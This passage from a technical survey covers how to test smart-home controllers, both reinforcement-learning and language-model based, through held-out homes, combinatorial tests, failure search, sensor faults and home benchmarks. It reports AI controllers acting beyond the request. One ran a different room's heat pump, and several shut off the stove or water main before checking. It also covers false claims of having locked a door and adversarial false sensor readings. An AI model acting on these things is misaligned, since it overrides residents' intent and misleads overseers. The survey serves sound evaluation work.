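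Fixed tests also let different groups compare their work. Taboga and colleagues complain that researchers studying transfer often build their own test environments, which are hard to reproduce. Their benchmark covers 6,000 buildings but still divides them into fixed training and test sets.

Failing a prepared scenario shows that the controller can fail in that situation, at least in the simulator, but passing shows only that this version handled it. A pass doesn't show which cue the controller used, how it would handle a situation that nobody wrote down, or how often it will fail in daily use. Adding more scenarios from the same team may not help much. If everyone on the team assumes that people at home carry phones, the new scenarios will contain that assumption too.

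### Whether a safety layer makes surprises harmless

For some hazards, what the controller has learned matters little if a safety layer checks every command. On the travel day, a layer that enforces "the door stays locked while everyone is out" will block the 18:00 unlock, even though the controller has learned to follow the clock. The same layer would block an unlock caused by a random command, a software bug or a cue nobody had thought of.

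This works if the layer has a property that covers the hazard, can detect whether that property holds, and can keep the home safe by refusing a command. The second condition fails with the guest, because a layer that relies on the same phones as the controller will also treat the house as empty and let the controller turn off the heating on a freezing night. Adding a motion sensor might solve this, but only if the guest moves.

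Restricting a controller's commands may not keep the results within the same limits. Boitel and Zhang's controller can choose temperature settings only within a comfort range, which rules out extreme requests. But a leaky house with a small heater can stay cold at any of those settings.

The blocking layer can't supply a command that the controller never sends, such as the command to unlock the door in a fire, which Jarvis would not send. It also doesn't help the resident who arrives at 16:00 and finds the door locked. The clock policy has violated no safety property, so the layer has nothing to block, but the controller has failed at its task.

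Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable program with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach much worse states. A competent controller may therefore find a sequence of commands that the safety layer permits individually but that leads to a state the layer's properties don't cover. An evaluator can test the layer by giving it only the sensors it will have in the real home, then running the travel day, the guest's evening and the early arrival. If the layer stops the failure on the travel day but not the other two, the household still needs a controller that handles those two scenarios correctly.

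## Producing scenarios the designers did not plan

Several procedures can produce scenarios for situations the designers have not thought of. They appear below in roughly the order a tester would use them. Holding out data comes first because it must happen before training.

### Holding out whole homes, households and seasons

Developers commonly choose test days at random. If they hold out a fifth of the days in a simulated year this way, about 96% of the held-out days come directly before or after a training day. Each of these days has the same house, the same family and nearly the same weather as the training day next to it, so a high score on them is little evidence that the controller will work in a different house or for a different family.

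Holding out whole homes, households, seasons or device types is a harder test. A held-out home has a layout and insulation that the controller was not trained on. A held-out household might include a nurse who sleeps during the day, and a held-out season brings new weather and hours of daylight. Device types are harder to hold out, because some reinforcement-learning controllers have one fixed input per device and can't accept a new kind. For those controllers, the tester can hold out a different model of a familiar device, such as a lock that takes ten seconds to report its state instead of one second.

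Taboga and colleagues test controllers in buildings that differ to varying degrees from the training buildings. They train controllers on retail stores and test them on small offices, which have similar heating and cooling equipment, and on warehouses, where the equipment differs slightly. In a harder setting, they train on small offices and test on medium ones with different equipment. They also divide each controller's total reward by that of a rule-based controller in the same building, which makes scores from different buildings easier to compare.

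*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* explains that a cost function tuned to one building can't be transferred directly to another with a different underlying model, which is why testing on separate buildings matters. One of the field studies it covers used data from a single subtropical hotel. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022*, a competition that used models of 20 buildings, also treated it as an open question how well a trained controller would cope with new environments.

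A tester who holds out several kinds of unit can also see which kind of change makes the controller perform worse. For example, with ten homes, four households and four seasons (160 combinations), the tester could hold out two homes, one household and one season.

| New to the controller | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Nothing (available for training) | 72 |
| One of home, household or season | 66 |
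| Two of them | 20 |
| All three | 2 |

A controller might treat darkness as a sign that people are asleep, and fail only when the nurse's household is simulated on a winter afternoon. An average over all 88 held-out combinations could hide this failure, so the tester should report each row separately.

### Covering combinations of settings and events

Held-out homes still contain mostly ordinary situations. The tester can reach odd ones by starting episodes from unusual combinations of settings. The six parts of the example home have 14 possible values in total, and pairing values from different parts gives 81 combinations, such as "heater high, residents asleep". Nine starting states are enough to include every pair.

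| Run | Heater | Residents | Door | Window | Alarm | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Away | Unlocked | Open | Off | Closed |
| 2 | Off | Awake | Locked | Closed | Off | Closed |
| 3 | Off | Asleep | Locked | Closed | On | Open |
| 4 | Low | Away | Locked | Closed | On | Closed |
| 5 | Low | Awake | Unlocked | Closed | On | Open |
| 6 | Low | Asleep | Locked | Open | Off | Open |
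| 7 | High | Away | Locked | Closed | On | Open |
| 8 | High | Awake | Locked | Open | On | Closed |
| 9 | High | Asleep | Unlocked | Closed | Off | Closed |

Covering every pair of values takes at least nine runs, because the three heater settings and three occupancy values alone form nine pairs. None of these nine runs starts with everyone asleep, the door unlocked and the window open, so a controller that fails only in that situation would pass them all. Covering all 248 combinations of three values takes at least 18 runs.

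For a home this small, the tester can start from all 144 states. The method is more useful in large homes. If a home has 135 devices with two settings each, there are 36,180 pairs of settings on different devices, and eleven well-chosen starting states can cover them all.

*Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all defects come from interactions between a few settings, and that testing combinations of two to six values can come close to exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. A neural network may not follow this pattern, since its output can depend on many inputs at once.

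Even for ordinary software, testing combinations systematically doesn't always find more errors than random testing. *Combinatorial methods for testing Internet of Things smart home systems* (Garn, Schreiber and colleagues, 2022) reports that systematic tests found multiple errors in a real home-automation system, but random tests did nearly as well. The clearer advantage of systematic testing is that the tester knows exactly which combinations the controller has faced.

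The nine runs cover starting states but not the order of events. If each event sets one part of the home to one value, the example home has 14 possible events and 14⁵, or 537,824, possible sequences of five events. On a platform that takes five seconds to process each event, running every sequence would take about 156 days.

Covering ordered pairs takes far fewer tests. One event can directly follow a different one in 182 ways, and 14 sequences of 14 events can include them all, except for impossible orders such as leaving the house while asleep. NIST's *Combinatorial methods reduce costs for testing* lists a 2023 paper on ordered combinations for systems whose behaviour depends on their current state, as any home's does.

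### Random event sequences: the VetIoT evaluation

There are too many longer sequences to test them all, so the tester has to sample them. Nafis and colleagues built VetIoT to do this for safety layers. They argue that manual tests had not vetted these layers enough. For each test case, a researcher clicked through the platform's interface to create every event, read the logs, and reset the home by hand. This took so long that the original evaluations used only eight test cases for ExPAT, six for IoTGuard and five for PatrIoT. Researchers also tended to choose cases that showed their own layer working.

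VetIoT automates each step. Its testbed generator uses a configuration file to set up virtual devices on openHAB and install the home's apps, its safety properties and the layer under test. An event generator then produces a random sequence of events, such as "television on, air conditioner on, sleep mode on", and a simulator sends them to the platform one at a time. VetIoT then resets the home for the next case.

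Judging the outcome is the hardest step to automate, because neither the platform nor the layer reports whether the layer has worked. VetIoT therefore runs every sequence twice, once with the layer and once without, and compares the final state of each device. For a heater that is initially off, the comparison works as follows:

| Ends without the layer | Ends with the layer | Result for this device |
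|---|---|---|
| High | Off | The layer prevented an unexpected action |
| High | Low | Indeterminate |
| High | High | Nothing to report |

This comparison can't detect false blocks. If a television is on at the start and the layer wrongly stops an app from turning it off, VetIoT counts the block as a success. Missed violations are just as hard to detect, because a layer that lets a dangerous command through produces the same result as a safe sequence.

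Nafis and colleagues used VetIoT in three ways. One was fidelity testing, which repeated the original hand-made cases to check VetIoT itself. VetIoT reproduced all eight results for ExPAT, all five for PatrIoT and four of the six for IoTGuard. The researchers couldn't reproduce the other two by hand either, which they attribute to an incomplete description in the IoTGuard paper.

In stress testing, each layer ran in its own home on 140 new random cases of one to 15 events. In the largest group of 50 cases, ExPAT prevented unexpected actions in 15, there was nothing to report in 33, and two were indeterminate. IoTGuard had more indeterminate cases because some apps in its home triggered each other in a loop, so the run without the layer had no reliable final state for comparison.

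For differential testing, all three layers ran in the same home with the same safety properties and the same 140 sequences. ExPAT and PatrIoT behaved alike in most groups of cases, but IoTGuard prevented eight fewer unexpected actions than the other two. Nafis and colleagues attribute the difference to how IoTGuard enforces its properties, including the incomplete record of events that let the water valve close during a fire.

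The stress tests exposed a second flaw in IoTGuard. In a simplified example, one app opens the living-room window when the television turns on. The room later warms up, and another app turns on the air conditioner, although a property forbids running it with the window open. IoTGuard checks for chains in which one app triggers the next, so it allows the command because neither app triggers the other. Both flaws were in the version of IoTGuard that Nafis and colleagues rebuilt.

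The differential test also partly makes up for the weak comparison of final states. When two layers disagree on the same sequence, at least one has usually made a mistake, so the tester knows which cases to inspect. The same approach works for learned controllers, where the tester can run two of them, or two versions of one, on the same random sequences and examine the episodes in which they act differently.

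Random sequences are good at finding hazards that need only a few events. Among 140 sequences of one to 15 events from the example home, two particular events will occur in a row about five times. A hazard that needs five particular events in a row has about a 1 in 900 chance of appearing at all.

### Programs that search for failures

A program can reach longer chains by using the results of earlier episodes to choose the next one. One common method, the genetic algorithm, starts with a set of random scenarios and scores each by how close the home came to a violation. It keeps the highest-scoring scenarios, combines parts of them, makes small random changes, and repeats.

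This requires a score that shows progress before anything goes wrong. The violation checker that Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, built for simulated homes has one. For the property that humidity stays between 30% and 80% while people are home, its score is

score = −max[ (H − 80) / H, (30 − H) / 30 ]

where H is the humidity in percent. The score is 0.33 at 60% humidity, 0.03 at 78% and −0.05 at 84%, where the property is false. A yes-or-no checker would treat 60% and 78% alike, so the search would not know which scenario to develop further.

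Reinforcement learning can also guide the search, with a testing program choosing events or device commands and earning a reward for getting closer to a failure. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI and digital twins to make smart homes more secure* (2026) describes SmartTinkerer, which Manar Alalfi and Samad Chan built to test SmartThings apps in a simulated home. A language model first translates older apps into JavaScript so that existing collections of test apps remain usable. A reinforcement-learning program then tries actions such as unlocking doors and triggering sensors. Alalfi and Chan's paper, *SmartTinkerer: Bridging Smart Home Testing Gaps with LLM, Digital Twin & Reinforcement Learning*, was presented at the COMPSAC conference in 2025.

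SmartTinkerer found vulnerabilities 38% faster than random testing on average, with 64% fewer actions. If "38% faster" means 38% less time, each of its actions took about 1.7 times as long as one in random testing, so the reduction in actions overstates the reduction in time. The university's account omits the number of apps, vulnerabilities and repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the averages are.

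Huynh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing IoT Cross-rule Vulnerability Detection through Reinforcement Learning-Based Fuzzing*, searched for conflicts between household rules by fuzzing, which means feeding a system many varied inputs to provoke faults. Their program changed six conditions, including smoke, rain and wind speed, in a home with 12 rules for a window, a heater and an air conditioner. At 29% humidity and a wind speed of 21 km/h, for example, one rule opened the window because the air was dry and another closed it because of the wind.

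These results are preliminary. The search program earned the same reward for every conflict, so it kept finding the same easy one. Once it had found a temperature that kept the air conditioner on, it could vary the humidity and collect many examples of the window opening while the air conditioner ran. Huynh and colleagues plan to give more weight to new and unlikely types of conflict. A simple alternative is to reward only the first example of each type.

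A logic solver can find many such conflicts among 12 written rules without any search. Search is more useful for a neural network, which has no written conditions to compare.

Several studies have searched for failures in such networks, though not in homes. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) presents STARLA, which uses machine learning to predict which episodes will go wrong and guides the search towards them. STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes in two deep Q-learning controllers, one for balancing a pole on a cart and one for driving a car up a hill. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead places the trained controller in safety-critical situations and checks whether it handles them safely. In a simulated home, an episode could start with a burst pipe and the valve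 open.

A search for scenarios can also start from training logs, which record situations where the controller once failed. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways this can inflate the results. A failure recorded early in training may no longer occur once training has finished, and the search may only replay recorded failures. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each situation with the final controller and counts only new failures. Testers of home controllers should do the same.

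### Scenarios from people outside the team

Search programs can use only the events and variables already in the simulator. People outside the team can point out what is missing. A carer might ask what happens when a resident with dementia unlocks the door at night, and a firefighter might ask whether the window opens during a power cut.

These writers should not see the list of safety properties or the existing scenarios, because these would steer them towards hazards the team already knows about. They only need to describe the starting situation, what happens next, and what they would want the home to do. The tester then adds anything the simulator lacks and lists the scenarios it still can't represent.

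Two groups working separately can also give a rough idea of how many hazards both have missed. If one group describes 40 hazards and the other 30, with 12 in common, they have found 58 between them. The shared 12 are 40% of the second group's list, which suggests that the first group found about 40% of all hazards. The estimated total is therefore

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

and about 42 remain undiscovered. If both groups overlook the same kinds of hazard, perhaps because all the writers are healthy adults, the true number is higher.

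Having a language model play the resident can be an easier way to produce unplanned behaviour. Li and colleagues simulated a room with seven devices, including a heater, a window and a coffee machine, using outdoor weather recorded from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 minutes, a language model received the time, the indoor and outdoor conditions and the state of the devices, and chose new settings. The checker tested ten properties every minute. The home violated only four of them without a language model, and adding one raised the violation rate for every property to some degree.

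Li and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the unpredictability of human behaviour, but they didn't compare the models with real residents. Some violations may be model errors, since the models were small and are now old, and one example answer gives the room temperature first as 0 °C and then as 16 °C. A resident can also cause a violation that no automation rule could prevent, for example by opening a window before leaving. Such simulated residents are a good source of strange scenarios, but their violation rates are weak evidence about real homes.

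### Sensor faults and false readings

None of the methods so far requires a sensor fault. To test how the controller handles one, the tester changes the readings it receives but not the true state of the home. A reading can be missing, stuck at an old value, late or wrong. With one sensor for each of the six parts of the example home, these four faults make 24 single-fault tests. Faults in two sensors at once make 240 more, which a fast simulator can still run quickly.

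The tester should start each fault at several points in the simulation. A motion sensor that gets stuck while everyone is out may be harmless until somebody comes home. The tester should also run the household's existing rules with the same faults for comparison, because no controller can respond correctly to a false reading it cannot detect.

Random faults can understate the effect of deliberate ones. In *The ART of CityLearn*, Broda-Milian (2024) measured how false readings affect reinforcement-learning controllers that charge and discharge a building's battery. When an attacker had only past data on the controller's behaviour, the false readings changed its decisions about twice as often as random noise of the same size, and the noise had to be about ten times larger to have the same effect. Smaller changes to the readings were also harder to detect.

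False readings did much less damage to controllers that chose from a fixed list of charging levels than to those that could choose any level. Training against false readings reduced the damage further, but it also made the controller worse under normal conditions. In one comparison, the attack affected the specially trained controller less, but that controller still used more energy during the attack than the ordinary one. Testers should therefore report performance with and without the false readings, as well as the difference.

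### Which methods have reached learned controllers

Most of the home studies above tested written rules or the software around them. The evidence on learned controllers comes mainly from studies of building energy and simple control tasks.

| Method | Tested on learned controllers | Tested on rules, apps or hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out buildings | Taboga and colleagues | |
| Combinations of settings | | Garn and colleagues |
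| Random event sequences | | Nafis and colleagues |
| Search for failures | *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and *DreamTest*, outside homes | Toronto Metropolitan University; Huynh and colleagues |
| Language models as residents | | Li and colleagues |
| False readings | Broda-Milian, on battery control | |

Testers could use the methods in the lower rows on a controller that runs locks and alarms. Seo and colleagues say that SimuHome allows unlimited experiments, including stress tests of rare cases, but their published benchmark consists of 600 manually validated episodes. A tester could keep the simulator and replace those episodes with generated ones.

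### Reading the results

A search program deliberately seeks out episodes that cause violations, so finding them in 300 of 1,000 episodes does not mean the controller has a violation rate of 30%. The 300 episodes may also all show the same fault. A rate measured on randomly drawn episodes applies only to the collection they were drawn from. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) tested a language-model controller on 250 random examples, giving a margin of error of 6.2 percentage points. This margin does not account for kinds of request missing from the collection.

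To count distinct faults, the tester can shorten each failing scenario by removing one event at a time and rerunning the rest. If the violation still occurs, the removed event wasn't needed to cause it. A 15-event scenario may shrink to "resident leaves, motion sensor triggers", and dozens of others may shrink to the same two events. This works best in a simulator that gives the same result each time a scenario is rerun.

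Some unexpected behaviour breaks no safety property, so a person has to judge it. A controller that opens a window while the residents sleep might be clearing smoke, wasting heat or giving a burglar a way in. Two judges who don't know which controller they are looking at should decide independently whether the behaviour is dangerous, unhelpful, harmless or an improvement. They should also be able to reject a generated scenario that couldn't happen in a real home. If the behaviour is dangerous, the tester adds a safety property that covers it.

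After a developer fixes a fault, the scenario that revealed it belongs in the set that every later version must pass, but it no longer tests the unexpected. The tester should also generate close variations, such as the same events an hour later or in another home, because the fix may work only for the original case.

### When to stop and what to report

A search may find no faults because it is a poor search. The tester can check this by planting known faults in copies of the controller, such as unlocking the door at 18:00 every day, and counting how many the search finds. If it finds only 15 of 20, a clean result on the real controller is weak evidence that the controller has no faults, and the search needs more episodes or a better score. The planted faults should vary in difficulty, because a search that finds 20 obvious faults may still miss subtle ones.

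A workable stopping rule, fixed before testing begins, has three conditions:

- The controller has faced every held-out unit, every possible pair of starting values and every single sensor fault.
- The search has used its full budget of episodes without finding a new type of failure, and has found at least 90% of the planted faults with the same budget.
- A fresh batch of 3,000 random sequences has produced no new type of failure.

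If the third condition holds, the zero-violation bound implies that the chance of a new type appearing in the next random sequence is probably below 0.1%. If the batch reveals a new type, the developer fixes it and the tester draws another batch. The report should include the number of batches, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a batch with no new types by luck.

Once these conditions are met, further testing of this kind is unlikely to be worth the effort. Even then, a controller with a known serious fault is not acceptable.

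The report should show what the tests covered as well as what they found. The following form has invented entries for the example home.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Version 12; 11 earlier versions tested |
| Held out | 2 of 10 homes, 1 of 4 households, winter |
| Pairs of starting values | 81 of 81, in 9 runs |
| Ordered pairs of events | 180 of 182; the other 2 are impossible |
| Random sequences | Third batch of 3,000, each with 1–15 events |
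| Search | 10,000 episodes; 19 of 20 planted faults found |
| Outside writers | 58 hazards from two groups, 12 in common; 51 simulated |
| Sensor faults | 24 of 24 single faults, 240 of 240 pairs |
| Distinct failures | 9 found, 8 fixed, 1 minor fault remaining |
| Awaiting judgement | 4 episodes |
| Not simulated | 7 hazards, including a power cut and a guest without a phone |

The last row needs specific entries like this one, which lets a household that often has guests see that the tests did not cover its situation. The household could not learn that from a general warning that simulations are incomplete.

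## Testing controllers built on language models

When residents speak to a home in ordinary language, the right response is harder to define in advance. Suppose that on a winter evening, the window in the example home is open and the heater is off.

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| "It's cold in here" | Close the window, then perhaps turn on the heater |
| "Turn on the fan" | Explain that the home has no fan |
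| "Switch the smoke alarm off tonight" | Decline, because the alarm must always be on |
| "Set the heater the way my mother likes it" | Ask for the setting, unless the home has a record of it |

Several sequences of commands would warm the cold room, but they can differ in safety even when they end in the same state. For example, starting the heater before closing the window breaks a safety property, because the heater briefly runs with the window open. The home can't carry out the fan request, and the controller should not act on the alarm request. The controller should ask about the mother's setting rather than guess it.

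### Requests the home can't carry out

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some instructions are invalid because they name a device or function that the home lacks, and the model should answer these with an error code. Others mix valid and invalid operations. The model succeeds on an instruction only if it gets every operation right. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, one of 13 models tested, with and without four worked examples in its prompt.

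| Instruction | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| One valid operation | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| One invalid operation | 79.1% | 87.1% |
| Several valid operations | 13.9% | 45.7% |
| Several invalid operations | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Valid and invalid operations mixed | 2.1% | 23.4% |

The 0% may be due more to the output format than to the model's judgement. These instructions contain 2.3 operations on average. If the answer key requires one error code per operation and GPT-4o gave a single code for the whole request, the model would fail every instruction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall over individual operations, would still be about 61%, compared with the reported 55%. A few examples would easily correct such a misunderstanding.

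A program that answered every instruction with an error code would score about 39% overall, because that is the share of test instructions with a single invalid operation. Ten of the 13 models scored below this baseline when given no examples.

Half of the 600 episodes in SimuHome, by Seo and colleagues, are infeasible because the device is missing, the device is already at its limit, or the requested times contradict each other. To pass these, the controller has to find the evidence and explain the problem, not just refuse. When a resident asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, it turned on the one in the living room.

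Training can improve this skill. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on 204 successful episodes from GPT-5.1, and the models' success on infeasible requests rose by up to 26 percentage points. Neither model improved at coordinating two devices. Checking for a device and reporting that it is missing takes much the same steps each time, but a schedule needs a new calculation.

### Scheduling is the weak point

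Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents on six kinds of request, with 50 feasible and 50 infeasible episodes for each kind. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering.

| Request | GPT-4.1, feasible | GPT-4.1, infeasible | GPT-5.1, feasible | GPT-5.1, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Respond to an indirect request | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
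| Carry out an explicit command | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Act at a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Act when a device finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| Make two devices finish together | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 episodes behind each figure, the 56% in the last row has a 95% interval of about 41% to 70%.

Part of the difficulty comes from missing feedback. In more than 40% of successful episodes with explicit commands, the agent first made an invalid call, read the error message and corrected itself, but a scheduled command that fails later returns no error. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 immediately that its scheduled commands had failed, it recovered in 55–67% of cases. When they only asked it to review its own schedule, it recovered in at most 18.5% of cases where one device had to wait for another, and never when two devices had to finish together. A home platform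 that reported failed schedules might therefore help as much as a better model.

GPT-5.1's extra reasoning also makes it slower. It took 79 seconds on average to carry out a feasible explicit command, which is too long for someone waiting outside a locked door. GPT-4.1 took 23 seconds.

Newer models have the same weakness. *SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks and tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 85.2%, when it queried the home through tools, but it scored only 64.0% on automation tasks, such as setting up a rule that turns on the stair lights when a sensor detects motion. When it instead received a summary of the home and replied once, its average fell slightly to 83.5% but its automation score rose to 70.7%. GPT-5.4 also scored higher on automation with the summary (65.3%) than with tools (49.3%), which require more steps and so give a model more chances to make a mistake.

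Success also depends on the size of the home. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 95.3% in the simplest homes to 83.8% in the 135-device home, and the rate for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

### When a question is the best response

*SMH-Bench* includes vague complaints, such as a dining room that "feels like a steamer", and requests with a missing detail. The controller has to decide whether to act or ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% on these tasks with the summary and 91.3% with tools. Checking the current state can make a question unnecessary, as when a resident says "turn off the lamp" and only one lamp is on.

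Whether to ask also depends on the cost of a wrong guess. Suppose the controller's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong action costs L, and a question costs c in interruption. Asking is better when

(1 − p) L > c

Suppose a controller's guess is correct with probability p = 0.9, and asking the user carries a loss of c = 0.5. If turning on the wrong lamp carries a loss of 1, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1, so the controller should guess. If unlocking the wrong door carries a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10, so it should ask. A benchmark that gives every mistake the same weight can't test whether a controller makes this distinction.

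The testbed also needs a simulated resident who answers the controller's questions. The answers should come from a fixed record of what the resident wants, so that two controllers asking the same question get the same answer. Questions may not help much if the model can't use the answers. When Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask about indirect requests and corrected it after failures, its success rate rose from 44% to at most 54%.

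### Noticing danger before anyone asks

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that something is wrong in a home. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal and half are anomalous. Some samples are snapshots of 62 devices, such as one with an unlocked door in an empty house. Others are sequences of 20 to 4,732 events, such as one in which a tap is left running. The model labels each sample and names the devices responsible for any anomaly, but it doesn't operate any devices.

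Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score on the sequences, 67.6%. It flagged 91% of the anomalous sequences, but also 78% of the normal ones. A program that flagged every sequence would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, less than one point below Gemini's. GPT-5 labelled more sequences correctly than Gemini, about 63% against 56%, because it flagged just 22% of the normal ones. F1 does not reflect this advantage, and GPT-5 scored only 57.1% on it.

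*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets models act on an alarm in a simulated house with a robot, cameras, networked devices, and hazards that develop over time. Four tasks begin with the same smoke alarm but differ in its cause: a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking normally, or a faulty sensor. An overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm unless the controller turns off the stove, which leaves the controller a short time to look at the kitchen first.

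Astra scored highest of six models, at 61.9%, and fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. It is presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newest model in any of these tests. Across all six models, more than twice as many failures involved a prohibited intervention as a missed necessary one. Three of the models, including Astra, turned off the stove or the water main before looking at any image, even when the cause was harmless.

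That ratio depends partly on how many tasks have harmless causes. Whether the models overreacted also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Turning off the stove spoils a meal at worst, while a delay during a real fire could destroy the house, so some households would prefer the hasty controller. Evaluations need to count needless reactions and delayed responses separately, and to list needless emergency calls apart from needless stove shutdowns.

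*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* adds 50 cases of failure in a home, including power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. It reports that letting a model alternate between reasoning and acting shows promise on these cases, but adds little for controlling several devices. The cases cover ten categories, with an average of five each, which is too few to show that a controller handles any category reliably.

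### Training in a simulator that checks the result

A simulator that can check whether a request succeeded can also supply a training reward. *HomeFlow* (2026) turns each request into conditions that a program can test, such as "bedroom lamp on" and "heater target at 21 °C". It first trains small language models on simulated conversations that met every condition, then continues with reinforcement learning. The reward at step t is

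r = λ₁ (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) + λ₂ × success − c × blocked

Here mₜ is the share of conditions met after step t. Success is 1 if all the conditions hold at the end and 0 otherwise, and blocked is 1 if the simulator rejects the command. The progress terms add up to the final share minus the initial share, so switching a lamp on and off repeatedly doesn't increase their total.

The simulator blocks invalid commands, such as calls to functions that do not exist or settings beyond a device's range. Unlocking the front door at midnight is a valid command, so the model is not penalized for it unless one of the conditions involves the lock. To train the model for safety as well, the developers would have to penalize safety violations.

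Training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 31.9% to 87.0% on 1,678 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 85.8%, a difference of about 20 tasks, which could be due to chance. The small model also had an advantage because it was tested in the simulator it trained in. It did better than GPT-5.5 on simple commands (95% versus 73%) but worse on combined ones (80% versus 90%).

*HomeFlow* calls its set of tasks SmartHome-Bench. Zhao and colleagues had already used that name in 2025 for an unrelated benchmark, which tests whether models can spot anomalies in home videos. A "SmartHome-Bench" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

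### How each scoring method errs

The simplest way to score a controller is to compare its commands with an answer key, as HomeBench does. This method marks commands wrong over harmless differences. A controller fails an instruction if it puts quotation marks around the name of a mode, and Li, Guo and colleagues found formatting faults in about a third of GPT-4o's errors. The answers in the key can also be debatable. In one example, a resident asks to lower the volume from 28 by 3 percent, and the key accepts only 25, although 3 percent of 28 is less than 1.

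Comparing the home's final state with the goal lets the controller reach the goal in any way. For indirect requests, SimuHome checks only that the right quantity, such as temperature, changed in the right direction, so a controller that warms a cold room by a tenth of a degree passes. *SMH-Bench* is stricter because it requires other devices to stay unchanged, but this rule can penalise safe behaviour. If a resident asks for heat while the window is open, a controller that closes the window first has changed an extra device. Unless the task lists that change as allowed, this controller fails and one that heats the room with the window open passes. The list of allowed changes should therefore include closing the window.

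SimuHome also requires certain checks, such as asking which devices are in a room before operating one. This catches lucky guesses, but a controller can satisfy the requirement by making the query and ignoring the answer, or fail for skipping a query whose answer it already had. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), which uses the same simulator, instead has the controller declare which device it has identified and scores that declaration separately from the goal. If the device doesn't exist, the controller should declare none. The tester can then distinguish a controller that chose the wrong lamp from one that chose the right lamp but set it wrongly.

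Explanations and questions have no final state to compare, so most benchmarks use a second language model, called a judge, to grade them. Seo and colleagues compared their judge with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.826. That would mean agreement on about 91% of answers if half of them deserved a pass. *SMH-Bench* reports 98% agreement on 200 answers, without correcting for chance. Uncorrected agreement can be misleading, because if 95% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time.

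SimuHome takes the majority of three judgements. If each judgement is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But voting doesn't help if the judge misunderstands an answer the same way every time. GPT-5 both wrote and judged tasks in *SMH-Bench*, so a misconception about homes could affect both the task and the grade.

A judge might also accept a controller's false claim that it locked the door. SimuHome reduces this risk by giving its judge the full record of the agent's actions. It is safer still to have the simulator determine every fact it can and use the judge only to assess the wording. The tester can check the judge by giving it some answers that contain false claims.

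### Physical danger and needless refusal

The home benchmarks differ in whether they measure physical danger and in how they treat a controller that is too cautious.

| Benchmark | Does it test physical danger? | Does it penalise needless caution? |
|---|---|---|
| HomeBench | No | Yes, as a failed valid instruction |
| SimuHome | No | Yes, as a failed feasible episode |
| *SMH-Bench* | No | Yes, as a failed task |
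| SmartBench | Only whether the model recognises it | It has no requests to refuse, but reports false alarms |
| HomeFlow's SmartHome-Bench | No | Yes, as a failed task |
| HomeLoop | Yes, including fires, leaks and falls | Yes, as a prohibited intervention |

Most of these tests therefore record a needless refusal as the same kind of error as turning on the wrong lamp. Their infeasible requests test whether a controller rejects commands that can't be carried out, not commands that are dangerous. A controller could score 100% on these requests and still switch off the smoke alarm when asked, because the alarm exists and the command is valid.

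Ordinary chatbot tests don't fill this gap. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a study of voice commands in vehicles, points out that testing whether a model answers or refuses misses risks that arise when it chooses actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a filter can block harmful text before anyone reads it, but an action may be irreversible.

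*S³* (2026) pairs each dangerous household task with a harmless one that sounds similar. One pair is microwaving a credit card and microwaving a pizza, and another is pouring water on a toaster and pouring water on the plants. In the example home, "switch off the smoke alarm" could be paired with "test the smoke alarm". The tester should count a pair as correct only if the controller handles both requests correctly. A controller that refuses every request, or one that obeys every request, gets half the individual requests right but none of the pairs.

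A model can respond safely by warning about a danger as well as by refusing. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tests for warnings rather than refusals because developers can easily train a model to refuse. It also includes harmless cases that an oversensitive model would get wrong. On the unsafe cases, 18 models scored an average of only 30.65%. The models answered questions about everyday situations and did not control devices, so this figure is weak evidence about home controllers.

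Safety tests also need to distinguish refusal from inability. The judge in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts a refusal or a warning as safe, but not a failure to answer because the model lacked knowledge or didn't recognise something in the video. Similarly, a home controller should not count as safe if it leaves the smoke alarm on only because it can't find the command to turn it off.

### Hostile instructions in what the assistant reads

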